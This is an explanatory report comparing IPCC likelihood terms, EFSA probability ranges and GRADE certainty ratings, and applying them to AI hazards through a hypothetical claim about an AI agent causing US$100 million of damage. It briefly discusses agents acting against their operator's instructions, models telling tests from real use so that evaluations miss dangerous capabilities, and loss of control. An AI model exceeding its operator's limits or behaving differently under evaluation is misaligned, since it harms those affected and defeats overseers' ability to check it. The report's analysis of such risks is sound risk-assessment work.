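# Stating AI hazards when evidence is scarce: EFSA probability ranges and GRADE certainty ratings compared

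## Three ways to express scientific uncertainty

Organisations that advise governments or doctors on scientific questions rarely have all the evidence they would like, and many follow a fixed convention for stating how sure they are. Climate science, food safety and medicine each have a well-developed one. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, adds standard terms for likelihood and confidence to its findings. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the European Union agency that gives scientific advice on food and on animal and plant health, asks its experts for probabilities. Many organisations that write medical guidelines use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which rates the certainty of the evidence about a treatment as high, moderate, low or very low. People who assess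 hazards from artificial intelligence (AI) also need to state how sure they are, usually with less evidence, and could borrow from any of these conventions.

### How likely it is, and how good the evidence is

In everyday speech, people tend not to separate how likely something is from how good the evidence about it is. Suppose a weather service gives a 30% chance of rain tomorrow afternoon, based on radar, satellite images and years of checking its own forecasts. A traveller who landed on an unfamiliar island an hour ago and has seen a few clouds might also say 30%. Both estimates support the same decision about an umbrella. But a word with a local fisherman could move the traveller's estimate to 5% or 80%, while one more radar reading would probably shift the weather service's estimate only a little. The 30% figure does not show this difference, which matters to someone deciding whether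 to wait for more information before hiring a boat.

Better evidence does not always move a probability towards 0% or 100%. On a showery day, the best possible forecast may be a 50% chance of rain.

Confusing the two questions can mislead readers about a hazard in either direction. They may hear that the evidence for a danger is weak and conclude that the danger is small, although weak evidence is compatible with a large one. They may also be alarmed to hear that the evidence is excellent, even if it shows that the harm almost never happens.

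EFSA's experts give a probability, GRADE's users rate the evidence, and the IPCC has one scale for probability and another for evidence.

### The IPCC's likelihood and confidence terms

In the IPCC's Fourth Assessment Report, Working Group I, which covers the physical climate, mostly used likelihood to express uncertainty, while Working Group II, which covers impacts and adaptation, mixed likelihood with confidence (IPCC, *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches*, 2010). A meeting in July 2010 agreed on common rules for the next report. The resulting *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) gave author teams two ways to express how certain a finding is.

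The first is a list of likelihood terms, each with a range of probability:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so anything that is very likely is also likely. Writing "likely" rules out only probabilities below about 66%.

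The second device is confidence, which is expressed in words rather than numbers. Authors rate the evidence (its type, amount, quality and consistency) as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement about it as low, medium or high. They then use both ratings to choose a level of confidence, from very low to very high. No formula converts the ratings into a level, so the same pair can lead to different levels in different chapters. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that confidence "should not be interpreted probabilistically". High confidence means that authors think a finding is well supported, not that it has an 80% chance, or any other specific chance, of being true.

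Under the IPCC guidance, a team that can assign a likelihood to an event should have high or very high confidence in it, and may then leave the confidence unstated. Where evidence is limited and agreement is low, the team should give neither a likelihood nor a level of confidence, but write "limited evidence, low agreement" and explain why. It may not use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge, because that term is a definite claim about the odds. These rules guard against false precision, but they may leave the IPCC's readers with no probability at all on the questions that scientists understand least.

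Both devices have lasted. A chapter on the IPCC's language, *Uncertainty* (2022), still counts two typologies in current use.

### EFSA's probabilities

EFSA first dealt with uncertainty in its work on chemicals in food. EFSA's *Uncertainty in scientific assessments* begins its timeline with a 2007 opinion on uncertainty in estimates of what people eat and absorb. In 2013 its Scientific Committee, which develops methods for the whole agency, set out to write guidance for every kind of assessment. A public consultation followed in 2015, EFSA's expert panels began testing a revised draft in 2016, and the final version came out in January 2018.

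*Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018) asks assessors to express the combined effect of as many uncertainties as they can as a probability, and to describe the rest in words. The obligation to address uncertainty covers all of EFSA's scientific assessments, including those that involve no calculation. According to the guidance, assessors can still give a probability in those cases, because any well-defined conclusion is the answer to a yes/no question, and a person can always give a probability that the answer is yes. A question is well-defined if some study or procedure could, at least in principle, settle it to everyone's satisfaction.

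EFSA's later opinions give an idea of how widely the method can be used. For *Welfare of broilers on farm*, a 2023 opinion on chickens raised for meat, each expert expressed certainty in each summary conclusion by choosing one of three probability ranges (above 50%, above 66% or above 90%), and the group then reached a consensus through discussion. For *BSE risk posed by ruminant collagen and gelatine derived from bones*, a 2024 opinion on the cattle disease BSE, the experts had a mathematical model of how much infectivity could end up in gelatine from one infected animal, but they still had to judge as a group how much the uncertainties outside the model mattered.

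For judgements like these, EFSA recommends its approximate probability scale, a standard list of nine probability ranges with verbal labels. Benford and colleagues say they adapted it from the IPCC's scale. The most visible change is that EFSA's ranges do not overlap. "Likely" means 66–90% in an EFSA opinion but 66–100% in an IPCC report, which can mislead anyone who reads both. EFSA also tells assessors to choose the range first and treat the words only as an aid.

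EFSA did not adopt the IPCC's confidence scale. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018), a longer companion document by much the same team, explains why. Officials making a decision need to know the range of possible answers and how likely each one is, and a statement that the evidence is robust and the experts agree does not give them this information. A new study or a newly consulted expert may also raise a problem that nobody had considered, leaving the assessors less certain even though they have more evidence. EFSA therefore treats ratings of evidence and agreement as an aid to judging probability.

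A good objection to this, illustrated by the traveller on the island, is that a bare 30% does not show how little evidence supports it. EFSA's reply is partly that assessors may give a range, and widen it when they know little. The traveller might honestly say "somewhere between 10% and 66%". If assessors cannot exclude any part of the scale from 0% to 100%, they report the question as inconclusive.

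### GRADE's ratings of evidence

By the end of the 1990s, medical guideline writers were grading studies and advice with so many different systems of letters, numbers and symbols that doctors could not easily tell what a given grade meant. According to the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?*, an informal group formed in 2000 to produce a common system, which became GRADE. JBI, a research organisation for evidence-based healthcare, lists the group's members as methodologists, guideline developers, biostatisticians, clinicians and public health experts. They first published their approach in 2004. The GRADE Working Group now counts more than 120 organisations in over 20 countries that endorse or use GRADE, including the World Health Organization.

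GRADE's founders also worried that neglecting the quality of evidence could lead to misguided advice. Guyatt, Oxman and colleagues (2008), in *GRADE*, cite hormone replacement therapy after the menopause as a case where it did. In the 1990s many doctors recommended the hormones partly to protect the heart, because observational studies had linked them to less heart disease. Large randomised trials later found no such protection. A guideline that labelled the early evidence as weak would have given doctors some warning.

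A panel that uses GRADE judges the certainty of the evidence separately from the strength of its recommendation. In the GRADE Working Group's own example, a new blood thinner for people with an irregular heartbeat, the panel decides which outcomes matter, such as strokes, and rates the certainty of the evidence about the drug's effect on each one. It then also considers the balance of benefits and harms, costs and what patients want, and makes either a strong or a conditional recommendation. Readers can therefore tell a large benefit with weak evidence from a small benefit with strong evidence.

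GRADE's current definition of certainty is closer to EFSA's approach than its four labels suggest. It defines certainty of evidence as how sure one can be that the true effect lies beyond a stated threshold or within a stated range, for instance that a drug prevents at least ten strokes per thousand patients. EFSA would treat that as a yes/no question and ask for a probability. GRADE's users choose one of four labels, which have no percentages assigned to them.

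The larger difference between the two systems is their purpose. GRADE was developed for questions about the effects of choosing one medical intervention over another. *An overview of the GRADE approach and a peek at the future* (Alhazzani and Guyatt, 2018) describes an initial focus on trials and observational studies of treatments, with later extensions to diagnosis and prognosis, and lists animal and laboratory studies among the areas where guidance still needed work. *Core GRADE 1* (Guyatt, 2025), a recent restatement of the essentials, is limited to comparisons between care options and advice for individual patients. The GRADE Working Group's stated vision now includes decisions "across all sectors", but the system is still best suited to questions about what a treatment changes. Many questions about AI are instead about whether a certain kind of damage will happen, and how soon.

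### Why AI hazards test all three

Climate scientists have long temperature records, toxicologists can dose animals, and doctors can randomise patients. Assessors of AI hazards have comparable evidence for some hazards and almost no evidence for others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest survey of this evidence and calls it "uneven". Over 100 experts helped to prepare the report, which covers research published before December 2025.

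They rate the evidence as stronger for harms from AI-generated media and weaknesses in computer security. Investigators have documented many cases of fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images, and criminal groups already use AI in cyberattacks. However, systematic data on how common and severe the media harms are remain scarce. The evidence on manipulation is somewhere in the middle. Experiments show that AI-written text can change people's beliefs as effectively as human writing, but known cases of its use outside the laboratory were not yet widespread.

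Several developers added safeguards to new AI models in 2025 because their tests could not exclude that the models would meaningfully help a novice develop biological weapons. The tests left open how far the difficulty of obtaining and handling materials would still stop such a person. Another risk is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of 2025 lacked the capabilities for this, so there was no past case to count. For risks that depend on future capabilities, researchers use modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theory.

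A second difficulty is that AI systems change quickly. A toxicity study from ten years ago still describes the same molecule, but a developer may replace an AI model within months of a test. According to the report, the programming tasks that AI agents could reliably complete grew in one year from under ten minutes of human work to about half an hour. The models of 2026 can complete considerably longer tasks.

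The tests are also limited by what Bengio and colleagues call an "evaluation gap", meaning that results from before a model's release do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be in the world. Models have also become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so tests could miss a dangerous capability. Toxicologists do not have this problem, because testing a pesticide does not change its chemistry.

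Governments that wait for better data may leave people exposed to serious harm, but acting early may entrench measures that do not work. The report calls this the "evidence dilemma". Governments need something they can use in the meantime.

Each convention has a different limitation. Under the IPCC's rules, assessors describe the evidence for a hazard but give no probability when evidence is limited and experts disagree. GRADE's users would have to treat most tests of current models as indirect evidence, meaning evidence about systems or settings that differ in important ways from the ones in question, and many hazards might end up with the same low rating. EFSA's method needs only some relevant evidence, but the less there is, the more the result depends on expert judgement, which tends to be overconfident. The method also needs a well-defined question. "AI agents may cause serious damage"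 would be too vague, because two assessors could have different agents, years and amounts of damage in mind, and give very different probabilities even if they agreed on all the facts.

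## Writing a claim that can be rated

A claim about AI agents has to be written so that it is clearly either true or false before anyone can rate its probability or the certainty of the evidence for it. An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that carries out tasks by itself, for instance by running code, sending messages or making payments. Both EFSA and GRADE have rules for writing such claims.

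### EFSA's hypothetical study

A question can be well defined even if nobody could carry out the study that would settle it. Benford and colleagues give the example of the average body weight of everyone in the European Union at a given moment. Nobody can weigh hundreds of millions of people at once, but it is clear what doing so would mean, so the question has a true answer and experts can have varying degrees of certainty about it.

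No single measurement can establish some properties, such as whether a chemical is genotoxic (damages genetic material). EFSA allows assessors to define such a property by an official procedure, which consists of the data that the law or official guidance requires and the criteria for interpreting them. An assessor could similarly define a "dangerous" AI model as one that fails a named test. The claim would then be about the test, and whether the test predicts damage would be a separate question.

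EFSA's guidance also tells assessors to state the time, the population or place, and the conditions, such as current policy or a specified new measure. They then check each word of the draft. A word like "high" needs a number. "Negligible" and "safe" are worse, because they combine a judgement about how probable a harm is with one about whether that probability is acceptable. EFSA leaves the second judgement to the officials who asked for the advice. Those officials must also agree to the wording of the main question, but assessors can settle the wording of smaller questions among themselves.

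If assessors cannot define a question well, they should not give a probability for the answer. Benford and colleagues also doubt that such a question is suitable for scientific assessment. This seems too strict for new hazards, which are often vague because nobody yet knows what form they will take. However, when officials ask an open question, such as what scientists know about a subject, EFSA lets assessors leave the question open as long as their conclusions are well-defined.

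### GRADE's thresholds

GRADE used to define certainty as confidence that an estimate of an effect is correct, or that it is good enough to support a particular decision. The first half is awkward. If trials suggest that a drug prevents 13 strokes per 1,000 patients, nobody is confident that the true number is exactly 13, and few patients would care if it were 14. *The GRADE Working Group clarifies the construct of certainty of evidence* (Hultcrantz, Rind and colleagues, 2017) replaced the old definition with the current one, which refers to a threshold or range instead of the exact estimate.

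They illustrate it with a hypothetical drug from earlier GRADE guidance. In the combined trials, the drug reduces the share of patients who have a major stroke by 1.3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, runs from 0.6 to 2.0 points.

Suppose first that the drug is cheap, convenient and free of serious side effects. A guideline panel might then recommend it even if it reduced strokes by only 0.5 points. The whole interval lies above 0.5, so if the trials have no other weaknesses, the panel has high certainty that the benefit is large enough.

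Now suppose the drug also causes heart attacks in an extra 0.5% of patients. The panel might want a reduction in strokes of at least 1 percentage point to make up for this. The best estimate, 1.3, is still above that threshold, but part of the interval is now below it. Certainty falls to moderate even though the evidence about strokes hasn't changed, and the panel would probably make a weak recommendation instead of a strong one.

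EFSA's experts would answer the same two questions with probabilities. For a rough calculation, we can treat the interval as a bell curve centred on 1.3 and assume nothing else is known about the drug. The true reduction then has about a 99% probability of exceeding 0.5 points and about an 80% probability of exceeding 1 point. GRADE's certainty rating is also lower for the larger reduction, but it isn't expressed as a percentage.

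The threshold can also depend on who is deciding. Ticagrelor, a drug that prevents blood clots, may save one life a year for every hundred patients who take it after a heart attack. Hultcrantz and colleagues suggest that a rich country might be willing to pay for a smaller benefit than this, and so have high certainty that the drug does enough. A poor country might need ten lives saved per hundred patients to justify the cost, because the money could do more good elsewhere, and so could have high certainty that the drug does too little. Two panels can therefore read the same trials and publish different ratings, because they are rating different claims. Stating the threshold with each rating prevents confusion.

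The 2017 paper also sorted thresholds by their "level of contextualization", meaning how much of the decision they took into account. A "fully contextualized" threshold reflected all the important benefits and harms. A "partly contextualized" one only divided effects on a single outcome into sizes such as small or large, and a "noncontextualized" rating might cover only whether there was any effect at all. *GRADE guidelines 32* (2021) called ratings "minimally" or "partially" contextualized instead. *GRADE Certainty Ratings* (Hultcrantz, Schünemann and colleagues, 2025) reports that the levels led to inconsistencies between papers and confused some users, so the GRADE Working Group has dropped them. Users still consider context when they choose a threshold, but they now state only which threshold or range they chose.

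*Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reduces the choice to two thresholds for everyday use. Users can ask whether a treatment has any effect, or whether the effect exceeds the smallest difference that patients would consider important. In the paper's example, steroids for pneumonia prevented 29 deaths per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 6 to 52. If reviewers set the smallest important difference at 5 deaths per 1,000, they do not rate down for imprecision, because the whole interval is above 5. If they set it at 10, they rate down because the interval extends below 10.

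### From a vague sentence to the example claim

Almost every word in "AI agents could cause serious harm" fails EFSA's test. The main problem is "could", because it means no study can show the sentence to be false. The sentence would be true if an agent caused a disaster next year, and it might still be true if none did for fifty years. "Serious" is ambiguous, like "high", and it suggests a judgement about what officials should tolerate, as "safe" does. "Harm" might mean lost money, injuries or damage to public debate. The sentence also gives no period or place.

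The claim fails GRADE's test because it contains no threshold. If a panel rated it "low certainty", readers would not know whether the panel doubted that agents would do any damage or only that they would do a great deal of damage.

The following claim is hypothetical. It serves only to show how the methods work, and is not a forecast by any organisation:

> Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2029, an AI agent acting against its operator's instructions will cause at least US$100 million of damage in a single incident.

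This is the example claim. Medical reviewers usually define their target question by its population, intervention, comparison and outcome. For hazards, as *A primer on systematic reviews in toxicology* explains, reviewers replace the intervention with an exposure. *The Navigation Guide*, a review of whether the industrial chemical PFOA affects the growth of unborn babies, set out its question in this form. Its population was people studied before or during pregnancy or development, and the exposure was PFOA. The comparison was with people exposed to lower levels, and the outcomes included birth weight and length. The example claim can take the same form, with the threshold and the period listed separately:

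| Element | In the example claim |
|---|---|
| Population | All people, companies and public bodies in the world that could suffer a loss |
| Exposure | An AI agent that acts against its operator's instructions |
| Comparison | The same situation if the agent had followed its instructions |
| Outcome | Financial damage from a single incident |
| Threshold | At least US$100 million, at 2026 prices |
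| Period | 1 January 2027 to 31 December 2029 |

Several of these words still need EFSA's word-by-word check. The operator is the person or organisation that puts the agent to work and gives it instructions. The agent acts against those instructions if it does something they explicitly forbid or exceeds a limit they set. An agent told to cut costs that cancels the company's fire insurance has followed its instructions, however badly, so the loss does not count. Losses caused by a thief who uses an agent to steal do not count either, because the thief is the operator. If the thief tricks a bank's agent into making a payment the bank had forbidden, the claim does cover the loss. Someone interested only in agents that go wrong without outside interference would need a narrower claim.

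The comparison determines how much of a loss the agent caused. If an agent deletes a company's records and the company has no backup, the whole loss counts, even though a backup would have prevented most of it. Damage means money lost, the cost of repairs and compensation paid by the end of 2029, but not a fall in a company's share price. Deaths count only through compensation, which is a serious limitation because an incident that killed twenty people might cause well under $100 million in damage. An assessor who cared about deaths would write a second claim for them, as GRADE's users rate each outcome separately.

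Many copies of the same agent may also fail together. For the example claim, copies that fail for the same reason within 30 days count as one incident. The 30-day window is arbitrary, but without a rule like this, two assessors could agree on every fact about a thousand losses of $200,000 each and still disagree about whether the claim had come true.

The hypothetical study for this claim would be an investigation in early 2030 with access to every operator's accounts and every agent's records, so it would find incidents that companies had kept quiet. Anyone who checked the claim against news reports alone would be answering a slightly different question and would tend to find fewer incidents.

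The claim still doesn't specify which laws and safeguards it assumes, so it is about what will happen under whichever ones are in force during those three years. An official deciding whether to introduce a new safeguard would want two versions of the claim, one with the safeguard and one without. The difference between them would be the effect of an intervention, which is what GRADE's users normally rate. The example claim's only comparison is with what one agent would otherwise have done, so it is closer to a medical prognosis than to a question about a treatment. Hultcrantz and colleagues say that users should specify thresholds for prognosis too, so the claim fits GRADE, though less well than the stroke example does.

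A newer EFSA scheme may suit such claims better. *Guidance on protocol development for EFSA generic scientific assessments* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2023) describes a question by its agent, pathway, receptor, intervention and output, partly because the medical format was hard to apply across EFSA's many fields. An "agent" is anything that can have an effect, such as a virus or a pesticide, and the receptor is whatever experiences the effect. The scheme doesn't require a comparison, but it includes the pathway, which the example claim leaves open. An agent might do the damage through a payment system, a computer network or a factory. Assessors could divide the claim by pathway if they had different evidence for each.

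### Moving the threshold

One can restate the example claim in terms of a quantity, the largest loss from any one incident of this kind between 2027 and 2029, which counts as zero if there is no such incident. This quantity will have a single true value, and the claim is that it will be at least $100 million.

If an assessor raises the threshold from $100 million to $1 billion, the probability can only stay the same or fall, because every incident that passes the new threshold also passes the old one. If the assessor lowers it to $10 million, the probability can only stay the same or rise. Assessors can use this to check experts' judgements, since anyone who thinks a billion-dollar incident more probable than a $100 million one has made a mistake. Assessors who do not know which threshold officials care about can give a probability for each of several.

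In GRADE, by contrast, certainty is lowest when the threshold is close to the best estimate, and it can rise as the threshold moves away in either direction. In the stroke example, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1 point lowered certainty. If the panel raised it to 3 points, the whole interval would lie below it, and the panel could have high certainty that the benefit was too small.

Under the rules in *Core GRADE 2*, users rate their certainty that an effect is important if the best estimate from the combined studies is above the threshold, and their certainty that it is not important if the estimate is below. The example claim has no such estimate, because there are no combined trials of the largest loss in 2027–2029, so raters would have to choose a side themselves. From the same evidence, one panel might report low certainty that the loss will reach $100 million, and another might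 report low certainty that it will stay below that amount. Someone who read only the first report might be reassured, while someone who read only the second might be alarmed. Probabilities avoid this problem because the probability that the loss will reach $100 million also determines the probability that it won't.

The $100 million figure is just a round number. In a real assessment, it should come from the decision at hand, such as the loss above which a government would require operators to carry insurance. *GRADE Guidance* (2025) describes two main ways for medical panels to set thresholds. Panels can calculate thresholds from how much people value an outcome, or survey the decision-makers directly. For AI damage, a survey of officials and insurers would be easier to copy.

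Whatever the method, assessors should settle a claim's wording before they look at the evidence. For EFSA's work, More and colleagues recommend this because people who already know the results tend to adjust their questions to fit them. If an agent caused a loss of $80 million in 2027, someone who had expected a disaster would be tempted to say that $50 million had been the sensible threshold all along.

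## Rating a body of evidence with GRADE

Once they have a question and a threshold, GRADE users collect all the relevant studies and rate them as a group, one outcome at a time. The shortest current guide is Core GRADE, a series of seven articles that the *BMJ* published in 2025. Gordon Guyatt, one of GRADE's founders, and other methodologists wrote it because the guidance was spread over many papers, some out of date. Core GRADE is an independent proposal that the GRADE Working Group has not formally endorsed. The group's official source is the new GRADE Book. Cochrane (2025), a publisher of medical reviews, reported that the book brings major changes based on decision thresholds.

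### Outcomes and starting levels

GRADE users first list the outcomes that matter to the decision, including both harms and benefits. Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues allow at most seven outcomes per table in Cochrane's handbook for reviewers. An assessor of AI agents might list financial losses, deaths and leaks of private data.

GRADE starts evidence from randomised trials at high certainty and evidence from non-randomised studies at low certainty. Non-randomised studies start lower because of confounding. People who take a treatment usually differ from people who don't, for instance in how ill they are, and statistical adjustment may not remove the whole difference. Randomised trials assign the treatment by chance.

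The previous section looked at deaths in its example of steroids for pneumonia. Another outcome is how long patients stay in hospital. Nine randomised trials measured it, so the rating starts at high.

### Five reasons for rating down

The first reason is risk of bias, meaning flaws in a study that could push its result in one direction. For example, doctors who know which patients are getting a new drug may treat them differently in other ways. In *Core GRADE 4*, Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025) ask users to sort studies into low and high risk of bias and check how much weight each group has in the combined result. If high-risk studies have more than roughly 55–65% of the weight, users normally rate down. Otherwise, they compare the two groups' results. If the results are similar, which suggests that the flaws had little effect, users keep all the studies. If the results differ substantially,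 users rely on the low-risk studies alone. They don't rate down in either case.

In the three steroid trials with a low risk of bias, which had 1,288 patients and 69% of the weight, steroids shortened the stay by 1.00 day on average. In the six high-risk trials, which had only 359 patients, the reduction was 4.41 days. The reviewers used only the three low-risk trials. Combining all nine with those weights would have given a reduction of about two days, double the more trustworthy estimate.

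The number of flaws that makes a study "high risk" is partly arbitrary. Guyatt and colleagues cite three reviews that set the threshold at one, two and three flaws respectively, and they doubt that anyone will ever establish the right number.

Inconsistency means unexplained differences between the results of studies. In *Core GRADE 3*, Guyatt, Schandelmaier and colleagues (2025) advise users to look at how far apart the estimates are, whether their confidence intervals overlap, and which side of the threshold they lie on. In one hypothetical set of four studies, every study shows the risk falling by about a quarter, so the results are consistent. In another, two studies show the risk falling by more than half and two show it rising by 17% and 25%. Users would rate the second set down unless the reviewers had predicted a difference between patients or treatments that explained the split.

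Users also rate down for indirectness, the subject of *Core GRADE 5* by Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues (2025). Indirectness is a particular problem for tests of AI models, which the next section covers.

Users can rate down by two levels instead of one for imprecision if the confidence interval crosses the threshold and is very wide. In *Core GRADE 2*, Guyatt and colleagues give the example of a lower dose of steroids for vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels. The best estimate was 21 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 60 fewer to 36 more. Because the lower dose might prevent or cause many deaths, evidence from trials falls from high to low certainty for imprecision alone. Users should also be suspicious of very large effects in small trials, because later trials often fail to reproduce them.

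The last reason is publication bias, which arises when researchers or companies publish favourable results and leave others unpublished. *Core GRADE 4* cites a study of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The regulator judged 38 of them positive, and 37 of those appeared in journals. Of the other 36, 22 were never published and 11 were published as if they were positive. A doctor reading the journals would have found 48 favourable trials and 3 unfavourable ones. Reviewers can rarely see what is missing, so they record publication bias as either "undetected" or "strongly suspected". They should consider rating down if all the studies are small and industry paid for most of them. Tests deserve similar suspicion when AI developers run them on their own products and choose whether to publish the results.

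In the steroid example, suppose the three trials broadly agree, their patients match the target question and nobody suspects unpublished trials. The interval for the reduction in stay runs from 0.21 to 1.79 days. If the question is whether steroids shorten the stay at all, certainty remains high because the whole interval is above zero. If patients would only care about a reduction of at least half a day, certainty falls to moderate because the interval crosses that threshold.

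Users then record the result in an evidence table. The format in *Core GRADE 6* (2025) includes the relative and absolute effects, the certainty and a summary in plain language. A fuller format, the evidence profile, also shows the judgement on each reason for rating down. For the half-day threshold, which is hypothetical, the entry might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Days in hospital, adults with pneumonia |
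| Evidence | 3 randomised trials, 1,288 patients |
| Effect of steroids | 1.00 day shorter (95% interval 0.21 to 1.79) |
| Starting level | High |
| Risk of bias | Not rated down; 6 high-risk trials left out |
| Inconsistency | Not rated down (assumed) |
| Indirectness | Not rated down (assumed) |
| Imprecision | Down one level; true reduction could be under half a day |
| Publication bias | Undetected (assumed) |
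| Certainty | Moderate |
| In plain language | Steroids likely shorten the stay by an important amount |

GRADE's developers do not want users to treat the procedure as arithmetic, even though it looks like arithmetic. In Clarity Research's question-and-answer page, *Core GRADE*, a reviewer describes a single small trial with only a handful of events. By the reviewer's count, the certainty was higher than the data justified. The reply is that a rating should match the raters' considered overall judgement, and that they could rate such a trial down by two or even three levels for imprecision. This discretion prevents some absurd results. It also lets raters look for reasons to support an opinion they already hold, although they must at least put those reasons in the table.

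### Reasons for rating up

Users can also rate non-randomised studies up from low certainty. *Core GRADE 4* gives two reasons for doing so, a large effect and a dose-response gradient, and both apply only to studies that users have not already rated down.

Users consider raising the certainty rating one level if a treatment or exposure at least doubles or halves a risk, and two levels if it multiplies or divides the risk by more than five. Hidden differences between groups are unlikely to explain effects that large. In studies of sudden infant death, the odds of death were 4.46 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for those who slept on their backs, with an interval from 2.98 to 6.68. Because these deaths are rare, the ratio of risks is almost the same as the ratio of odds. The whole interval is above 2 and the best estimate is below 5, so the rating rises one level, to moderate.

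A dose-response gradient means that the effect increases with exposure. A gradient can appear even when the exposure isn't the cause. In several studies, people who drank more coffee had more pancreatic cancer, but smoking was the cause, and heavy smokers also drank more coffee.

The older guidance has a third reason to rate evidence up, which the GRADE Working Group still lists in its minimum requirements. Users can rate up if the remaining biases would have hidden an effect and the studies found one anyway. In Core GRADE, this is only a reason not to rate down. The difference could matter for AI agents, because companies have an incentive to keep accidents quiet. If incident reports show large losses anyway, the true losses are probably larger still, and an assessor following the older guidance might rate that evidence up. If the reports show small losses, an assessor should trust them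 less because of the same incentive.

### Harms that nobody can test in a trial

No one could run a randomised trial of the example claim, because it would mean giving some companies agents that disobey instructions and seeing whether this led to a loss of $100 million. Under the usual rule, any evidence on such a harm would therefore start at low certainty, and one serious weakness would lower it to very low.

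GRADE allows reviewers to start non-randomised studies at high if they use ROBINS-I, a detailed tool for judging bias in such studies. ROBINS-I already covers confounding, so reviewers then rate down for it as part of risk of bias. A 2026 review of heart drugs, *Comparative Effectiveness of Amiodarone Versus Lidocaine as Antiarrhythmic Therapy for Cardiac Arrest*, took this approach. A 2025 review of puberty-suppressing drugs, *Use of gonadotropin-releasing hormone agonists in transgender and gender diverse youth*, used the same tool but started observational studies at low, which risks penalising them twice for the same weakness. In *Assessing certainty of evidence*, the Australian government's health research council (NHMRC) starts both randomised and non-randomised trials at high, and observational studies at low.

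These choices should matter less than they seem to. In *Core GRADE 4*, Guyatt and colleagues expect reviewers to reach the same certainty level whether they take the ROBINS-I route or the usual one. Starting at high certainty mainly means that reviewers must explain why they lowered the rating.

As a compromise, the Navigation Guide, the environmental health method behind the PFOA review in the previous section, starts human observational studies at moderate, partly because researchers may not expose pregnant women to a suspected poison in a trial. But the lack of trials doesn't remove confounding from the observational studies, so they may be weak evidence even when they are the best anyone can get.

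A better reason for a high starting level is that confounding could not explain the result. *Core GRADE 4* makes such an exception for harms that only treated people can suffer. One study followed more than 97,000 people for 30 days after a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. It found bleeding in 1.64 per 1,000 and a perforated bowel in 0.85 per 1,000. People who haven't had the procedure almost never have either problem in a given month, so the study gives high-certainty evidence without a comparison group.

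Much of the damage in the example claim is like this. A company that has no agents cannot suffer losses from an agent exceeding its operator's limits. If assessors had a register of all the agents at work last year and all the losses they caused, they could have high certainty about how often such losses occurred, even without a trial. The colonoscopy study had something close to that, with a large administrative database and a fixed follow-up period. A list of AI incidents compiled from news reports would not show how many agents were running without trouble. Even a perfect register would describe only last year's agents, while the example claim is about agents in 2027–2029.

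### When nearly everything is rated low

*Not Every Input Needs Everything* (Mai, Tran Quy and colleagues, November 2026) reviews 2,289 studies of routing in AI and applies GRADE to the evidence. Routing is deciding which part of a model, which of several models or which agent should handle a piece of work. It concerns efficiency rather than hazards, but an assessor of hazards would recognise the studies' weaknesses. About 38% of the comparisons were at high risk of bias, three quarters of the empirical papers did not report how much results varied between repeated runs, and researchers chose their own baselines.

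Mai and colleagues adapted GRADE's five reasons for rating down to this material. According to their methods section, descriptive findings started at high certainty, and claims that one family of methods performs better than another started at low. Of their eight main findings, one descriptive finding ended at moderate, three findings at low and four at very low. Every comparative claim ended at low or very low.

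The low starting level may not be the main cause of the low ratings. According to the caption of their ratings table, which contradicts the methods section, all ratings started at high and lost one level for each serious concern. The ratings fit the caption better. Their best-supported comparative claim, about methods that work inside a single model, had two serious concerns, risk of bias and indirectness, and ended at low, two levels below high. If it had started at low, the same concerns would have taken it to very low, where the other comparative claims ended. Evidence with this many serious concerns is rated low or very low from either starting point.

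Evidence that starts at low certainty in GRADE drops to very low, the bottom rating, after one serious concern, so a second or third concern cannot lower it further. Statisticians call this a floor effect. Similarly, if an exam is so hard that most students score zero, the scores cannot distinguish those who know a little from those who know nothing.

The findings that Mai and colleagues rated very low differed considerably in how well they were supported. One was that methods that merge several models' answers save computing power less often than methods that train a classifier to pick a model. This result remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, though only narrowly. Another was that the more often a family of methods improves quality, the less often it saves computing power. The correlation was −0.54 across all the studies but only −0.13 among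 those from named journals and conferences, so it may be an artefact. A third was that remedies that work for one kind of routing would also work for another. The reviewers inferred this from how often remedies appeared in different fields, without any direct test. A research funder would want to treat these three findings differently, but they all have the same rating.

If GRADE rates eleven of a dozen AI hazards very low, the ratings don't help an official with limited money decide which of those eleven to investigate. The official would also see little progress as the evidence improved. Suppose the evidence on the example claim started at low and had four serious concerns, and a new incident register resolved two of them. The rating would be very low before and after. A defender of GRADE could reply that the labels are correct because the evidence is poor, and that spreading it over four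 levels would make some of it look better than it is. This is a fair answer for a reader who only wants to know whether to rely on a finding.

The evidence table keeps most of the detail that the label leaves out, so assessors of AI hazards should publish the reasons next to every rating. They could also add finer steps at the bottom of the scale, but the GRADE Working Group discourages "modified GRADE approaches".

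## Judging what tests of current AI models say about later ones

The example claim is about AI agents at work between 2027 and 2029, so every test so far has involved an earlier model. Most of the tests took place in simulations, and they measured behaviour such as cheating rather than losses in dollars. These gaps make the evidence indirect, and GRADE includes a procedure for deciding how much indirectness should lower a certainty rating.

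### GRADE's test for indirect evidence

Trial patients nearly always differ in some way from the patients a doctor wants to treat, so a difference alone is no reason to rate down the certainty of the evidence. In *Core GRADE 5*, Guyatt and colleagues ask users to judge whether each substantial difference between the studies and the target question is likely to change the size of the effect substantially. If so, users rate down by one level, or occasionally two.

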